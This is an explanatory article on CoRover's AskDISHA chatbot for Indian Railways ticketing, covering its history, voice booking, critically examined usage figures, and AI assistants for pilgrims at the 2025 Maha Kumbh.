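# Ankush Sabharwal on AskDISHA, India's railway chatbot, and AI in public services

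## Who Sabharwal is and how AskDISHA began

AskDISHA is the chatbot of the Indian Railway Catering and Tourism Corporation (IRCTC), the state-controlled company that sells Indian Railways tickets online. It has answered passengers' questions since October 2018, and a later version, AskDISHA 2.0, also books and cancels tickets. DISHA stands for Digital Interaction To Seek Help Anytime, and *disha* is Hindi for "direction". CoRover, a conversational-AI company in Bengaluru, built the chatbot and hosts it. Ankush Sabharwal co-founded CoRover in 2016 and is its chief executive. He has spoken publicly about the railway work since December 2018, first in a press release and later in interviews. Nearly all the numbers in his account come from CoRover, IRCTC or their partners, which all benefit from reporting high figures.

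### The ticket seller and its queue

IRCTC's website and app let passengers use the Passenger Reservation System from a phone or computer. This government computer system, which dates from 1986, allots seats and keeps track of reserved berths, waiting lists and cancellations across the network. IRCTC also runs catering and sells tours, but it does not run the trains. The central government held 62.40% of the company's shares in March 2025, according to the directors' report on India Infoline.

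IRCTC began selling tickets online in August 2002 and sold 27 on the first day, according to its own *Internet Ticketing*. In the financial year ending 31 March 2025, it sold 506.5 million tickets online, for about 890 million passengers and ₹702.15 billion in fares. Sales grew the following year to an average of 1.453 million tickets a day, with a record of 1.84 million on 19 August 2025, according to the Indian news agency IANS (2026). IRCTC now handles about 89% of all reserved tickets.

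The load is very uneven. The rush for last-minute tickets, which the railway sells under a scheme called Tatkal (Hindi for "immediate"), starts at ten in the morning. IRCTC's busiest minute of 2024-25 was 10:01 on 12 March 2025, when it sold 30,155 tickets.

Passengers also have many questions. Indian Railways sells waitlisted tickets, so a passenger can pay and still not know whether there will be a berth. To find out, they look up the PNR, or Passenger Name Record, the number that identifies a booking and its status. Others want to know how to cancel or what has happened to a refund. Microsoft (2021), whose cloud service AskDISHA ran on, listed all of these in a press release as things passengers ask the chatbot. According to the same release, before AskDISHA existed the questions were highly repetitive, yet people waited a long time for answers by phone and email, and some turned to unverified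 sources. The reservation system's capacity gives a rough idea of how enquiries compare with bookings. The government's *From Queues to Clicks* (Press Information Bureau, 2026) put the existing capacity at 32,000 bookings and 4 lakh enquiries a minute, more than twelve enquiries for every booking. The railway helpline, 139, still takes about 2.2 lakh calls a day in 13 languages, IANS reported.

### From a travellers' app to a chatbot

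CoRover started out making an app to help travellers find one another. According to the origin story the company publishes, Sabharwal was on a train from Delhi to Bengaluru in 2014 when a fellow passenger's mother fell unconscious. He and others looked for a doctor on board but found none, and the family had to get off at the next station. The next day, while walking through the coaches looking for a socket to charge his phone, he met a doctor. An app that connected people on the same train, bus or flight would have helped the family find the doctor, and in 2016 he founded the company to make one, with Rahul Ranjan, Manav Gandotra and Kunal Bhakhri.

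CoRover's early product was an app that connected co-passengers and let them chat without an internet connection, according to *CoRover wins Best Mobile App Award*, a short item in the Daily Excelsior, a newspaper from Jammu, where Sabharwal's family lived. CoRover also offered the chat feature to other companies for use in their own apps.

Sabharwal's background was in banking software. He told Sramana Mitra in the interview *Bootstrapping an AI Chatbot Startup with a Paycheck* (2023) that he came from Rajouri, a remote district in the far north, and joined the IT company Wipro in 2004 on a scheme that combined a job with a degree. He started CoRover part-time and put a quarter of his salary into it. The other founders also worked part-time in those years, and friends and a small outside firm wrote much of the technology.

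Sabharwal drew his argument for chatbots from banking. He told Mitra that banks sell much the same accounts on much the same software, yet customers rank them, so the difference must lie in how a bank deals with people. He said customers could now reach a company through many channels at once, and no company could keep adding call-centre staff to match. He also thought that having people do "highly repetitive and mundane tasks" was a poor use of them.

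On this basis, CoRover sold "chatbot as a service". At the time, a company that wanted a chatbot would typically license a toolkit from a firm such as IBM and pay a second firm to build the chatbot with it. CoRover offered to provide the toolkit, build the chatbot and run it. Sabharwal also claimed a technical advantage. A conventional chatbot sorts each message into an "intent", meaning one thing a user might want, and its builders have to supply sample phrasings for every intent. He told Mitra that Google's toolkit required at least 15 per intent, while CoRover's system could work with one. CoRover started with travel because people need more help when they are away from home and have no family or friends to ask.

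IRCTC was the first customer he counts as meaningful. His account of winning it is not entirely consistent. He told Mitra that rivals were quoting six months to a year to build an assistant, while CoRover arrived with a finished product, but he also called the product "nascent" and agreed that it was not ready for general use. In one part of the interview, it then took a year to a year and a half to go live; in another, it took two to two and a half years to "convert" IRCTC. The longer figure, perhaps counted from the first approach, would cover almost the whole life of the company to that point. The price probably mattered more, since CoRover charged IRCTC nothing and earned its money from advertising inside the chatbot. Sabharwal wanted the users and their data, and said he would have thought the service worthwhile even if it had stayed free forever.

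### October 2018

AskDISHA began as an English text service on IRCTC's website, and the Android app was to follow. It launched publicly on Saturday 13 October, according to Business Standard's *Now, IRCTC's chatbot 'AskDisha' will answer all your queries about trains* (2018).

The chatbot ran on CoRover's own platform, and IRCTC's site presumably needed only a short piece of code to open a chat window in the corner of the page. This setup would have let CoRover change its software without altering the ticketing software.

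Officials promised that the chatbot would handle queries about "all aspects of the services that IRCTC provides", speak several regional languages and respond to voice. The first version did much less. According to Business Today's *IRCTC gets a new AI-based assistant called 'Disha' to help resolve problems* (2018), preset questions appeared as the user typed. If none of them fitted, the user could finish the sentence and press enter to see other questions that might be related. A user who found nothing useful could leave feedback or vote the suggestions down. The chatbot could explain payment methods or fare concessions, the two examples in Business Insider India. It could not list the trains between two stations or give a PNR's status, and for those it sent the user to the right page of the site.

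The 2018 AskDISHA was more like a searchable list of frequently asked questions than what people now call a chatbot. Sabharwal has said this was deliberate. If a passenger asked about taking a pet on the train, he told Mitra, the chatbot would ask whether they wanted to know the process for carrying a pet, and it would show the answer only after they said yes. CoRover required this confirmation "even if you were 99% sure", because a wrong answer would end up as a screenshot on Twitter. His 2023 recollection matches what Business Today's reporter saw in 2018, but few other parts of the launch story have such independent support.

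Accounts differ on who made AskDISHA. DNA (2018), an Indian newspaper, described the chatbot as the joint work of IRCTC and CoRover. In its own press release that December, which Punekar News published as *CoRover’s ChatBot for IRCTC, AskDISHA, resolves 2mn customer queries* (2018), CoRover presented the chatbot as a product it had designed and owned.

The company said in that December release that AskDISHA received 2 million queries in its first 45 days, or about 44,000 a day. That was a lot for a new service from a company with no full-time founders, but IRCTC's site had around 4 million visitors a day at the time, so there was only about one query for every 90 visitors.

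Other numbers in the release are less credible. It uses the same figure of 2 million for queries in one place and users in another, though one user can ask several questions. CoRover also claimed an average of 10,000 "active queries" at any moment and an average visit of two minutes. Those averages would mean about 7.2 million visits to the chatbot every day, well above the number of people who visited the website. Most likely, the 10,000 was a peak or a capacity that someone recorded as an average.

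Sabharwal told Mitra he remembered 90% of users hitting the system around ten o'clock, when new tickets opened. IRCTC's busiest hour up to March 2025 was a Tatkal hour in March 2024, with 185,513 bookings, about 15% of an average day's sales that year. Far more people try for Tatkal tickets than get them, so the share of users could be much higher than the share of sales, but it is unlikely to be 90%. The rush is still a real engineering problem. Sabharwal said in a Google Cloud customer story that CoRover's peak traffic is more than ten times its usual load.

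### Why answering questions came first

A chatbot that only answers questions can work from a fixed set of texts that someone at IRCTC has checked. It does not need to know who is asking, because rules such as those on pets are the same for everyone. It therefore needs no login, has no personal records to protect and takes no payments. If it fails at 10:01, people can still buy tickets in the usual way.

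Each further step requires more of the chatbot. To report the status of a PNR, it has to retrieve the right record from the live reservation system. To cancel a ticket, it has to verify that the user is entitled to cancel it. Booking is harder still, because the chatbot must get the date, stations, class and passengers' names right, then take payment, all while seats are selling out. A misunderstanding at that point means somebody loses a fare or misses a journey. With the 2018 design, a misunderstanding usually meant one more click, though a passenger who acted on a wrong answer about refunds could also lose money.

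The first AskDISHA could handle easy questions, but passengers most need help with harder ones. Someone on a waiting list wants to know about their own ticket, and the chatbot could only show them where to look.

### What Sabharwal wants AI in public services to do

Eight years later, in a November interview for i24NEWS's *India has a different ambition in the global AI race* (2026), Sabharwal said that AI "should benefit all of our citizens". India has about 1.4 billion people and 22 constitutionally recognised languages, and the hope is to reach those who are not rich, well connected or fluent in English. Sabharwal said of the contest to build the largest models, "I think we are not in the race," and argued that India should put its effort into platforms and practical tools instead.

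Many people in Indian technology agree with him. Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the IT company Infosys, argued in August that value will move from chips and models to applications, and that India should aim to be the "AI use-case capital of the world", according to IANS's *India to Lead AI Revolution* (2026). But "not in the race" only partly describes what India is doing. Ghosh (2026), in *Made In India AI Sarvam To Build 1-Trillion-Parameter Model*, reported that the start-up Sarvam plans to train a very large model of its own. The government's AI programme launched another home-grown family of models in late November, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). CoRover also has a family of language models, BharatGPT, and Gupta (2025), in *Conversational AI Architect*, listed Sarvam among its competitors. Sabharwal's remark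 makes most sense as a statement about size, since he wants India to have its own models but sees no need for them to be the biggest.

His boldest claim in the interview was that "if any AI system works well in India, it works everywhere." Prime Minister Narendra Modi had made nearly the same claim at a summit in New Delhi in February, according to a summary on his office's website (PMINDIA, 2026).

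The claim has some merit, because India is a hard place to run a conversational service. The ten o'clock rush would strain any software, and speech may be even harder to handle. People routinely mix languages as they talk, which *Dialect Matters* (2026) identifies as an added difficulty for speech recognition. In *Vimarsha*, Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading speech-recognition models on 100 hours of audio in all 22 languages, including field recordings and difficult clips from everyday settings. The ranking of the models changed substantially under these conditions. A system that did well throughout would have shown that it can handle conditions that clean studio recordings don't test.

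But Bhogale and colleagues also found that accuracy varied with where speakers came from and who they were, so a system with a good national average can still serve particular groups poorly. For AskDISHA's voice booking in May 2025, Business Today (2025) listed English, Hindi, Hinglish (a mixture of the two) and Gujarati. If that list was complete, the service had to handle only two of the 22 languages.

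The word "everywhere" is harder to defend. Handling heavy traffic and mixed Hindi and English does not prepare a system for Portuguese, another railway's refund rules or another country's privacy law. India's ambassador to the United States, Vinay Kwatra, warned technology executives in September that what works in Seattle will not work in India, as Prokerala's *AI must deliver for ordinary Indians* (2026) reported. His point that usefulness depends on local circumstances applies equally to Indian products used abroad. IRCTC's traffic is weak evidence here too, because passengers would have come to the site for tickets even without a chatbot.

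CoRover has believed from the start that its chatbot could work abroad. In the December 2018 release, its chief operating officer, Manav Gandotra, said the company could put the chatbot on "any travel network anywhere in the world". According to the company profile that Microsoft published, CoRover had business customers in the United States, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Japan by January 2021, and its user traction was highest in India. Better evidence for Sabharwal's claim would be a foreign railway adopting the system and finding that it met passengers' needs.

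## Booking a ticket by chat and voice, and how many people do it

CoRover added the harder functions to AskDISHA one at a time. By January 2021, the chatbot took spoken and typed questions in English and Hindi and answered queries about refunds and PNRs, according to CIO Insider's *IRCTC Transforms Customer Experience through Microsoft-Made Chatbot AskDISHA* (2021). A trial version of AskDISHA 2.0 added booking in September 2022. ThePrint's *Newly launched Chatbot of IRCTC getting remarkable response* (2022) quotes an IRCTC official, who told the news agency ANI that passengers could now buy a ticket "in a conversational manner", by voice, typing or clicks. That version also let passengers check the status of a refund. They may have been able to do so earlier, but the 2021 article doesn't make clear whether the chatbot could check a refund's status or only explain how refunds work.

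On 31 December 2024, IRCTC added generative AI to AskDISHA, which lets it write new answers instead of choosing from prepared ones. A passenger can now ask a question aloud, and the software turns the speech into text, writes a reply and reads it out. IRCTC calls the new part a "generative response layer", which suggests that the AI model writes the answers to questions while bookings still follow fixed steps. That would be a sensible division, because booking a ticket for the wrong date can be costly.

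### One booking from start to finish

A passenger opens the chat window on IRCTC's website or app and asks for a ticket. CoRover's product page, *AskDISHA 2.0*, describes the booking as "guided". The passenger then gives the journey details, picks a train, confirms their identity and pays, according to Urban Acres' *IRCTC launches voice‑based ticket booking via AI*.

Speech is most likely to cause trouble at the start of a booking, when the passenger gives the stations and date. "Delhi" could mean New Delhi, Old Delhi, Hazrat Nizamuddin or Anand Vihar, which are separate stations some kilometres apart. In Hindi, *kal* means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow", but in a booking it can only mean tomorrow. Plausible mistakes, such as hearing the 13th instead of the 30th, are worse because they are harder to notice. IRCTC sells tickets only up to 60 days ahead, so a later date would fail at once,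 and a passenger might notice a misheard station because the list of trains looks unfamiliar. But a wrong date within the 60 days could go unnoticed if the passenger's train also runs that day.

The main protection against mistakes is that passengers can mix speech, typing and clicks, so someone who sees the wrong station on the screen can correct it by hand. This helps less if a passenger chose voice because they can't read. It would help them if AskDISHA read the whole booking back aloud before payment, but neither CoRover nor Business Today mentions this.

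Next the passenger chooses a train and class. The risk here is delay, since a berth that was free a minute ago may be gone. The ticket also needs the passenger's name and age, and names are hard for speech software to recognize. AskDISHA 2.0 keeps a list of saved passengers, so repeat bookings are faster and users don't have to say or spell the same names again. The list can't help with a first booking, and a mistake in a saved name would carry over to later tickets.

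The passenger confirms their identity by entering a one-time password (OTP), a short code that the service sends to their phone. The code replaces the password for their IRCTC account. This may be the most useful part of the design for someone who takes the train twice a year and has forgotten that password. But the code can arrive late, and anyone holding the phone can read it.

To take payment, IRCTC's ticketing system sends customers to the website of their bank or a payment company, so IRCTC doesn't receive their card details, according to the *Indian Railway Catering & Tourism Corporation Ltd Directors Report* for 2024-25. Chatbot bookings presumably work the same way. Sometimes the bank takes the money but the reservation system issues no ticket. Payment and refund problems are the largest source of complaints about IRCTC's online ticketing.

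AskDISHA 2.0 lets a passenger retry a failed transaction within 15 minutes. This should save entering the journey again, but neither CoRover nor Business Today claims that the berth stays reserved in the meantime. This matters mainly in the Tatkal rush, when the berth could be gone long before the 15 minutes are up. If the bank did take the first payment, a retry can also leave the passenger temporarily charged for two fares.

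IRCTC's wider refund rules probably protect these passengers more than anything in the chatbot. Since December 2023, when a customer pays but gets no ticket, IRCTC has started the refund the same day instead of the next day. In August 2024 it extended the same-day rule to cancelled tickets and to waitlisted tickets that never got a berth.

If the payment goes through, the passenger gets an electronic ticket, which they can view, download, print or share from the chat. They can also change the boarding station there later. To cancel, they type "Cancel ticket", log in with a mobile number, pick the booking, check its details and confirm, and then they get a text message. To trace a refund, they first choose whether it is for a cancellation, a failed transaction or a Ticket Deposit Receipt (a claim for a refund in cases that ordinary cancellation doesn't cover). Business Today reported that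 the passenger must then enter the PNR. That can't be quite right for failed transactions, because a payment that produced no ticket normally has no PNR. The chatbot presumably accepts some other reference.

### Two languages and a mixture

CoRover says its platform supports more than 100 languages. For AskDISHA 2.0, it lists English, Hindi and Hinglish. Business Today and Urban Acres also listed Gujarati, but a June 2026 ANI report, carried by Asianet Newsable, listed only the other three. Gujarati may work in only part of the service, or IRCTC may have tried it and dropped it. One of the two outlets that mentioned Gujarati may also have copied the other.

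The gap between three languages and 100 is understandable. A platform's total can include every language a client could switch on, and software can translate a typed question about pets into dozens of them without much harm if the wording is slightly off. Booking by voice is harder because, to sell tickets in Tamil, for example, the system would have to recognise thousands of station names as Tamil speakers pronounce them, along with dates and passengers' names, and someone would have to test all this before any tickets were sold.

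The claim about 100 languages doesn't show what a railway passenger can do with AskDISHA. The chatbot is of little use to someone who speaks only Tamil or Bengali, eight years after officials promised to support several regional languages.

### How many tickets the chatbot sells

IRCTC has published two annual counts of chatbot tickets: 11.04 lakh (1.104 million) for the financial year 2023-24 and 8.12 lakh (812,000) for 2025-26. Multiplying the 2025-26 daily average of 1.453 million online tickets by 365 gives a total of about 530 million for that year.

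| Financial year | Chatbot tickets | All IRCTC online tickets | Chatbot's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023-24 | 1,104,000 | 452,983,000 | 0.24% |
| 2024-25 | no count in the directors' report | 506,528,000 | unknown |
| 2025-26 | 812,000 | about 530 million | 0.15% |

In 2023-24, about one ticket in 410 came through the chatbot, and two years later about one in 650. ANI nevertheless credited AskDISHA in 2026 with "playing a major role" in booking. In 2022, the official who announced the service expected at least 25% of customers to switch to it eventually, which is about 100 times the highest published share.

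Lack of publicity is an unlikely explanation. IRCTC has sent billions of push notifications for its own products, and it lists chatbot booking among those they advertised.

The 91% rise in tickets that IRCTC reported for 2023-24 is poor evidence that booking by chat was catching on, because nearly all of it came from comparing a full year with about half of one. The rise implies about 578,000 tickets in 2022-23, but booking opened to the public only in late September 2022, so that year's count covers about 190 days. On those dates, the chatbot sold about 3,040 tickets a day in its first half-year and about 3,020 a day in the next full year. These daily figures would change if many passengers had used an earlier trial.

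By 2025-26, sales through AskDISHA had fallen to about 2,220 a day. The annual count fell by 26% in two years, while IRCTC's total online sales grew by about 17%. The directors' report for 2024-25 mentions "steady growth in bookings" through AskDISHA but gives no number. If sales did grow that year, they exceeded the 2023-24 total of 1.104 million and then fell by more than 26% in a single year. The generative AI upgrade did not bring a surge in bookings in 2025-26, its first full year.

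ANI's report does not mention the fall. One possible cause is RailOne, an app that the railways launched in July 2025 to combine their services. It was handling about 965,000 ticket bookings a day by August 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau. Passengers who moved to it may have had less reason to open IRCTC's app and the chatbot inside it. Another possible cause is the campaign against fake accounts, in which IRCTC deactivated 30.3 million suspicious user IDs in 2025. If touts had been buying some of their tickets through the chatbot, those sales would have disappeared. There is no direct evidence for either cause, but RailOne seems more likely because it gave ordinary passengers an easy alternative.

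IRCTC also reported "Total Revenue" of ₹162.21 crore (about ₹1.62 billion) from chatbot tickets in 2023-24, or about ₹1,470 a ticket. IRCTC is very unlikely to have earned that much, because its own charge, called a convenience fee, is between ₹10 and ₹30 a ticket before tax. Even at ₹30 each, the chatbot's tickets would have brought in only about ₹33 million. According to IRCTC's *26th Annual Report 2024-25*, its internet ticketing business had revenue of ₹14.26 billion on 506.5 million tickets that year, or about ₹28 a ticket.

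The chatbot's "revenue" is almost certainly the fares passengers paid, most of which IRCTC passes on to the railways. It works out to ₹1,470 a ticket, close to the average of about ₹1,363 that IRCTC's customers paid across all online sales in 2023-24.

### Ten billion interactions

Microsoft gave much larger numbers in January 2021, crediting AskDISHA with more than 10 billion interactions and 178 million passengers since its launch, according to CIO Insider. The same article put the chatbot's traffic at about 150,000 queries a day.

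These figures must count very different things. Reaching 10 billion queries would take about 183 years at 150,000 a day, or 274 years at 100,000 a day, and AskDISHA had been running for a little over two years. If it had received 150,000 queries every day, the total would have been about 122 million. The 10 billion "interactions" would then amount to about 82 for every query. There would also be fewer queries than the 178 million passengers, so many of those passengers can't have asked anything.

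In its announcement, as CIO Insider relays it, Microsoft does not define an interaction. It could be a message, a tap on a button or each appearance of the chat window on a page. Counting each appearance would best explain the total, which is about 12 million a day, or about three for every daily visitor the website had in 2018.

A large total for interactions is almost no evidence of how many people bought a ticket or got a useful answer, because no fixed rate converts between interactions, queries, users, tickets and passengers. Suppose a woman asks the chatbot twice about a refund, taps ten buttons and leaves. She counts as one user, two queries and perhaps a dozen interactions, but no tickets. If her brother then books one ticket for a family of four, he adds one user, one ticket and four passengers. The company may count either of them again as a new user the next week.

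The official quoted in ANI's 2022 story attributed a billion users to CoRover's whole platform, which other companies also use. ANI opened the story by reporting that more than a billion people, which would be most of the population of India, had used the new chatbot during its trial launch. It seems to have applied the platform's number to the chatbot. A billion users is an enormous claim even for the platform, and the official did not explain how anyone had counted them.

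### Questions matter more than sales

AskDISHA is a minor channel for buying tickets, but it looks much more useful as a place to ask questions. In August 2022 it received around 9.5 million queries, or roughly 306,000 a day, according to the official ThePrint quoted. Passengers bought only about 3,000 tickets a day through it once booking opened. Some of the queries were booking requests, but even if every ticket had taken ten messages, booking would account for only about a tenth of the total.

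Answering more questions also saves IRCTC more than adding ways to pay. Most people who book through the chatbot are already on IRCTC's website or app, where they could have bought the same ticket without it, so IRCTC gains little from the sale. People whose questions go unanswered are more likely to call or email, which staff then have to deal with.

Microsoft claimed that AskDISHA had cut queries by phone, email and social media by 70% and improved customer satisfaction by the same percentage. It is odd for two such different measures to give the same result, and CIO Insider's account of the announcement has no starting figure for either. It is therefore safer to treat the 70% as a sign of what Microsoft and CoRover thought the chatbot was for.

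A bad chatbot, however, can receive more queries than a good one, because people rephrase and try again when it fails to help. Booking by voice could also matter a great deal to the few passengers who can't fill in a web form and would otherwise pay an agent or travel to a station. Selling a ticket to one of them is worth more than answering many questions about Tatkal hours. But IRCTC's totals don't separate spoken bookings from typed ones, so outsiders can't tell how many such passengers there are. The average chatbot ticket cost about 8% more than the average online ticket in 2023-24, which doesn't suggest that poorer travellers use the service most, though larger families on each ticket could also explain the difference.

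On current figures, the chatbot is mainly useful for answering questions. The railways also expect enquiries to keep outnumbering bookings. They are replacing the old reservation system with one that should handle more than 150,000 bookings and 4 million enquiries a minute, or about 27 enquiries for every booking.

### The new website

IRCTC opened a trial version of a redesigned booking site at 9 pm on 15 July 2026. Officials said it had no unnecessary captchas, pop-ups or flashing graphics, according to ThePrint's *New user-friendly website for train ticket booking launched* (2026). It also had fewer booking steps and showed the seats available in every class. NDTV's *IRCTC Unveils New Ticket Booking Website After 2 Decades, Beta Version Live* reported that the old site stayed in service and linked to the new one from its homepage. IRCTC planned to release the final version after connecting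 the site to the new reservation system.

It is unclear whether the new site includes AskDISHA. The Press Information Bureau's August 2026 account of railway ticketing describes the redesign and a long list of other digital services but doesn't mention the chatbot. This is only weak evidence that the site lacks it, because the list covers software from the Centre for Railway Information Systems, the railways' own technology body, and AskDISHA comes from CoRover.

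Even if the chatbot stays, the redesign weakens the case for booking through it, because a guided chat helps most when the ordinary form is slow and confusing. Passengers may also take some of their questions elsewhere. In 2021, they could ask AskDISHA how likely a waitlisted ticket was to be confirmed. RailOne now gives them an AI prediction during booking, before they pay.

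## Helping pilgrims by phone at the Maha Kumbh of 2025

In January 2025, CoRover launched an assistant for pilgrims at the Maha Kumbh, who might have no internet connection. The Kumbh Mela is a Hindu festival that rotates among four Indian cities, where pilgrims bathe in sacred rivers. The 2025 gathering took place in Prayagraj, in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh, from 13 January to 26 February. The government expected 45 crore (450 million) visitors and counted more than 66 crore, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Mahakumbh 2025* (2025). That is nearly half the population of India, so the total almost certainly counts many people more than once. About 5 crore people bathed on 29 January alone.

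Pilgrims came from all over India and spoke dozens of languages. Many of their questions, such as where to sleep or which days were best for bathing, could wait, but someone looking for a hospital or a lost parent needed an answer at once.

### Two assistants with similar names

The festival's official chatbot was Kumbh Sah'AI'yak, a pun on *sahayak*, Hindi for "helper". Prime Minister Modi launched it on 13 December 2024, a month before the festival. The Week's *Multi-lingual AI chatbot to assist visitors during Maha Kumbh Mela 2025* credits it to the Prayagraj Mela Authority, which runs the festival, and UPDESCO, the state's IT agency. Samagra, a consultancy that works with Indian governments, brought the partners together with support from the Gates Foundation, according to Bagga and Gupta's account on its website, *Kumbh Sah'AI'yak* (2025). The Indian company Krutrim hosted the language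 model, and Bhashini, the government's translation service, handled the languages.

Mahakumbh AI Sahayata (*sahayata* means "help") was CoRover's assistant. CoRover launched it with the Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC), a government-backed network for online trade, and it ran on CoRover's BharatGPT. Both assistants worked on WhatsApp, which makes them even easier to confuse, but only Sahayata took ordinary phone calls.

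The launch came late. ONDC and CoRover announced Sahayata on 30 January, the eighteenth of the festival's 45 days. Three of the six main bathing days had already passed, and those three drew about 64% of the bathers across the six.

The day before, between one and two in the morning on 29 January, a crowd broke through barricades near the meeting point of the rivers, and people died in the crush. Officials took nearly 15 hours to announce a death toll of 30, according to Newslaundry's *No police support, failure of admin* (2025). The official toll later rose to 37. The BBC found 26 more cases in which families received partial compensation in cash, and 18 further deaths for which families received nothing.

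Mahadev Singh, a pilgrim from Mumbai whose relative went missing that night, told Newslaundry that he had tried the police and the festival's emergency helpline. His calls at 3:39 and 3:50 am went unanswered. An automated line could have answered, but it would have been of little use to him unless officials were supplying it with live updates on closed routes and missing people.

### What CoRover and ONDC promised

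Pilgrims could phone Sahayata or message it on WhatsApp to ask about directions, festival schedules, places to stay and emergencies, according to the launch release, which SugerMint published as *ONDC & CoRover Launch ‘Mahakumbh AI Sahayata’ with BharatGPT* (2025). The assistant would answer in more than 14 languages, and the release repeats CoRover's figure of more than 100 for its technology as a whole.

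It is unclear what help the service offered in an emergency. The release refers to "emergency assistance" in one place and "emergency contacts" in another, and reading out a phone number is much easier than sending an ambulance. Sharma mentioned only contacts in *ONDC & CoRover Introduce AI Sahayata to Guide Mahakumbh Pilgrims*. The text of the release gives no number for calling the service, though posters at the site may have carried it.

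CoRover said Sahayata could handle 100,000 simultaneous "queries/calls", and Sabharwal said this would ensure that "no pilgrim is left unheard". That figure combines two very different demands, because software can deal with a WhatsApp question in seconds, while a phone call occupies a line until the caller hangs up.

If the number does apply to calls, it is far more than anyone could have needed. At two minutes each, 100,000 simultaneous calls would come to 72 million a day, more than the number of people who bathed on the busiest day. TelecomTalk reported that the mobile operator Jio handled 20 million voice calls at peak times, presumably per day.

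A much smaller capacity, even 1,000 routine calls about bathing times, would still have helped the staff of the festival's 1920 helpline. There were around 150 of them, according to Informatics' *NIC at Divya Bhavya Digital Maha Kumbh 2025* (2025), a review by the government's IT agency. Even all working at the same time, they could have taken only 150 calls at once.

### One call from speech to answer

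When a pilgrim phones Sahayata to ask the way to the railway station, software has to turn the speech into text, find an answer and read it aloud, as it does for a spoken question to AskDISHA. CoRover has not described in detail how Sahayata works, but in Analytics Insight's *From Mahakumbh to Metaverse, Taking AI beyond Internet Connectivity*, Sabharwal listed speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis as parts of the company's platform.

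Noise can cause an error immediately. The caller may be standing near a loudspeaker with people shouting around him, and a basic phone call often loses the high frequencies that help a listener tell consonants apart. AskDISHA's voice booking has a similar problem, but its users can correct a misheard word on the screen. On the phone, the assistant would have to repeat the question and ask the caller whether it had understood.

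His dialect may make things worse. He might speak Bhojpuri, which is common in Bihar and eastern Uttar Pradesh, and the release doesn't list the 14 languages, so Bhojpuri may not be one of them. Numbers are a particular risk. The site had 30 pontoon bridges, and the Hindi for 23, *teis*, sounds much like the Hindi for 30, *tees*. If the software gets his bridge number wrong, it could give him directions that start from the wrong place.

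Giving directions is harder on a call than on WhatsApp, where a pilgrim can share his position and receive a map link. A caller has to describe where he is, perhaps in a temporary city of tents he has never seen, and then remember the spoken directions.

The system can also make mistakes when it translates his question into another language to search for an answer. The team behind the official chatbot therefore drew up a glossary of more than 500 festival names that the software should leave untranslated, so that *Shahi Snan*, the main ritual bath, would not become "Royal Bath" in English. They also matched more than 100 pairs of terms that pilgrims used for the same thing and corrected the pronunciation of more than 250 words. CoRover may have done similar work for Sahayata, but it has not published any account of it.

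Even if the software understands every word, its answer may be out of date. Hira Lal Singh, another pilgrim, told Newslaundry that he lost five members of his family at 5 a.m. on 29 January, when police tried to block the way with barricades. Directions that were correct at midnight could have sent people towards those barricades. Someone has to tell the system when a route closes, and it is unclear from the release who would have done so.

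### Who can use a phone line

A phone line works on a cheap handset with no data plan. The caller doesn't need to read, install anything or create an account. The official chatbot's web version required a login, and Bagga and Gupta reported that this put people off, especially tech-savvy users who didn't want to share their phone numbers.

Sabharwal also presented the phone line as an answer to poor connections, but the evidence for that is mixed. Data speeds did fall in the crowds, with the median 5G download speed dropping by more than 40% between early January and 26 January, according to measurements by the speed-testing company Ookla reported in TelecomTalk. The weekly median on 4G was as low as 13 megabits per second, which is still far more than a WhatsApp message needs. The Ministry of Communications told parliament in *Telecom Infrastructure for Maha Kumbh Mela 2025* (2025) that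 the network never reached its peak capacity.

Neither source is conclusive, because the ministry was judging its own arrangements and only people with a working connection can run a speed test. A phone call depends on the same mobile network, so it may also fail when a mast is overloaded. The strongest reason for offering a phone line is that many pilgrims had no smartphone or could not read well enough to use one.

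Some pilgrims had no phone. Outside a lost-and-found centre after the crush, two men told Newslaundry that their missing wives, aged 60 and 62, would not remember a relative's number. For people like these women, the telecom company Vi gave out bracelets of sacred beads engraved with a family contact, according to Ogilvy's *Vi Number Rakshak*. The bracelet was probably more useful than any chatbot to an elderly woman lost in the crowd, because a stranger with a phone could call her family for her.

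### Sabharwal's measures of success

When Analytics Insight asked how he measured the impact of the pilgrimage service, Sabharwal named the number of pilgrims served, the time taken to resolve a query, less reliance on staff, the use of different languages and feedback from local authorities. He said success should not rest on "vanity metrics".

These are sensible measures, but CoRover and ONDC do not appear to have published results for any of them. There is no public resolution time, count of calls or callers, estimate of work saved or breakdown by language. Sabharwal told Analytics Insight that the service had shown what BharatGPT could do "on a large scale", but gave no figures.

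In April 2025, a member of parliament asked what the government had done to make the festival accessible in many languages. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's reply, *Multilingual Accessibility During Mahakumbh* (2025), covers the official chatbot, a toll-free railway number and a tourist line, but not Sahayata. The review in Informatics also leaves it out. Both concentrate on the government's own services, so the omission doesn't prove that few people used Sahayata, but it does mean that any feedback from local authorities remains private.

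Sabharwal still uses the kind of number he warned against. Later in the same interview, he said CoRover had 1.3 billion users, and in November 2026 he told i24NEWS that its platforms had more than a billion. Neither total measures whether pilgrims in Prayagraj found what they needed, such as a hospital.

### What the official chatbot's builders reported

Kumbh Sah'AI'yak's developers published much more about their chatbot. It used retrieval-augmented generation, searching a collection of texts and then having a language model write a reply from what it found. The collection contained more than 600,000 words on rituals, transport, accommodation and medical help. The team arranged the text as questions and answers to keep the model from making things up, and added menus for common requests. They also built an automated system to test the replies.

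More than 300,000 pilgrims used the chatbot before and during the festival, according to Bagga and Gupta. That is about one user for every 2,200 visits, despite a launch by the prime minister and publicity on the official website, on social media and around the festival site. English and Hindi were the most used languages, followed by Gujarati. People asked mostly about travel and places to stay.

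IANS's *Mahakumbh* (2025) had reported on 26 January that "millions of devotees" had already used the chatbot. Samagra's lower figure is more believable, since it was published after the festival by people who had good reason to report a high one. IANS may have been counting visitors to the festival's website, which had 3.3 million visitors in the first week of January. The electronics ministry's figure of more than 15 lakh "transactions" is a count of operations by language software across the festival, such as translating a sentence or reading one aloud, and a single spoken question could produce several.

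Bagga and Gupta reported errors but gave no error rate. Speech recognition "often led to incorrect transcriptions", and the language models handled local dialects poorly. Tight limits on what the chatbot could say reduced invented answers but left some replies incomplete. Pilgrims also wanted to talk freely instead of choosing from menus. Sahayata probably had these problems too, since it had to handle the same accents and much the same questions, and its callers had no on-screen menu to fall back on.

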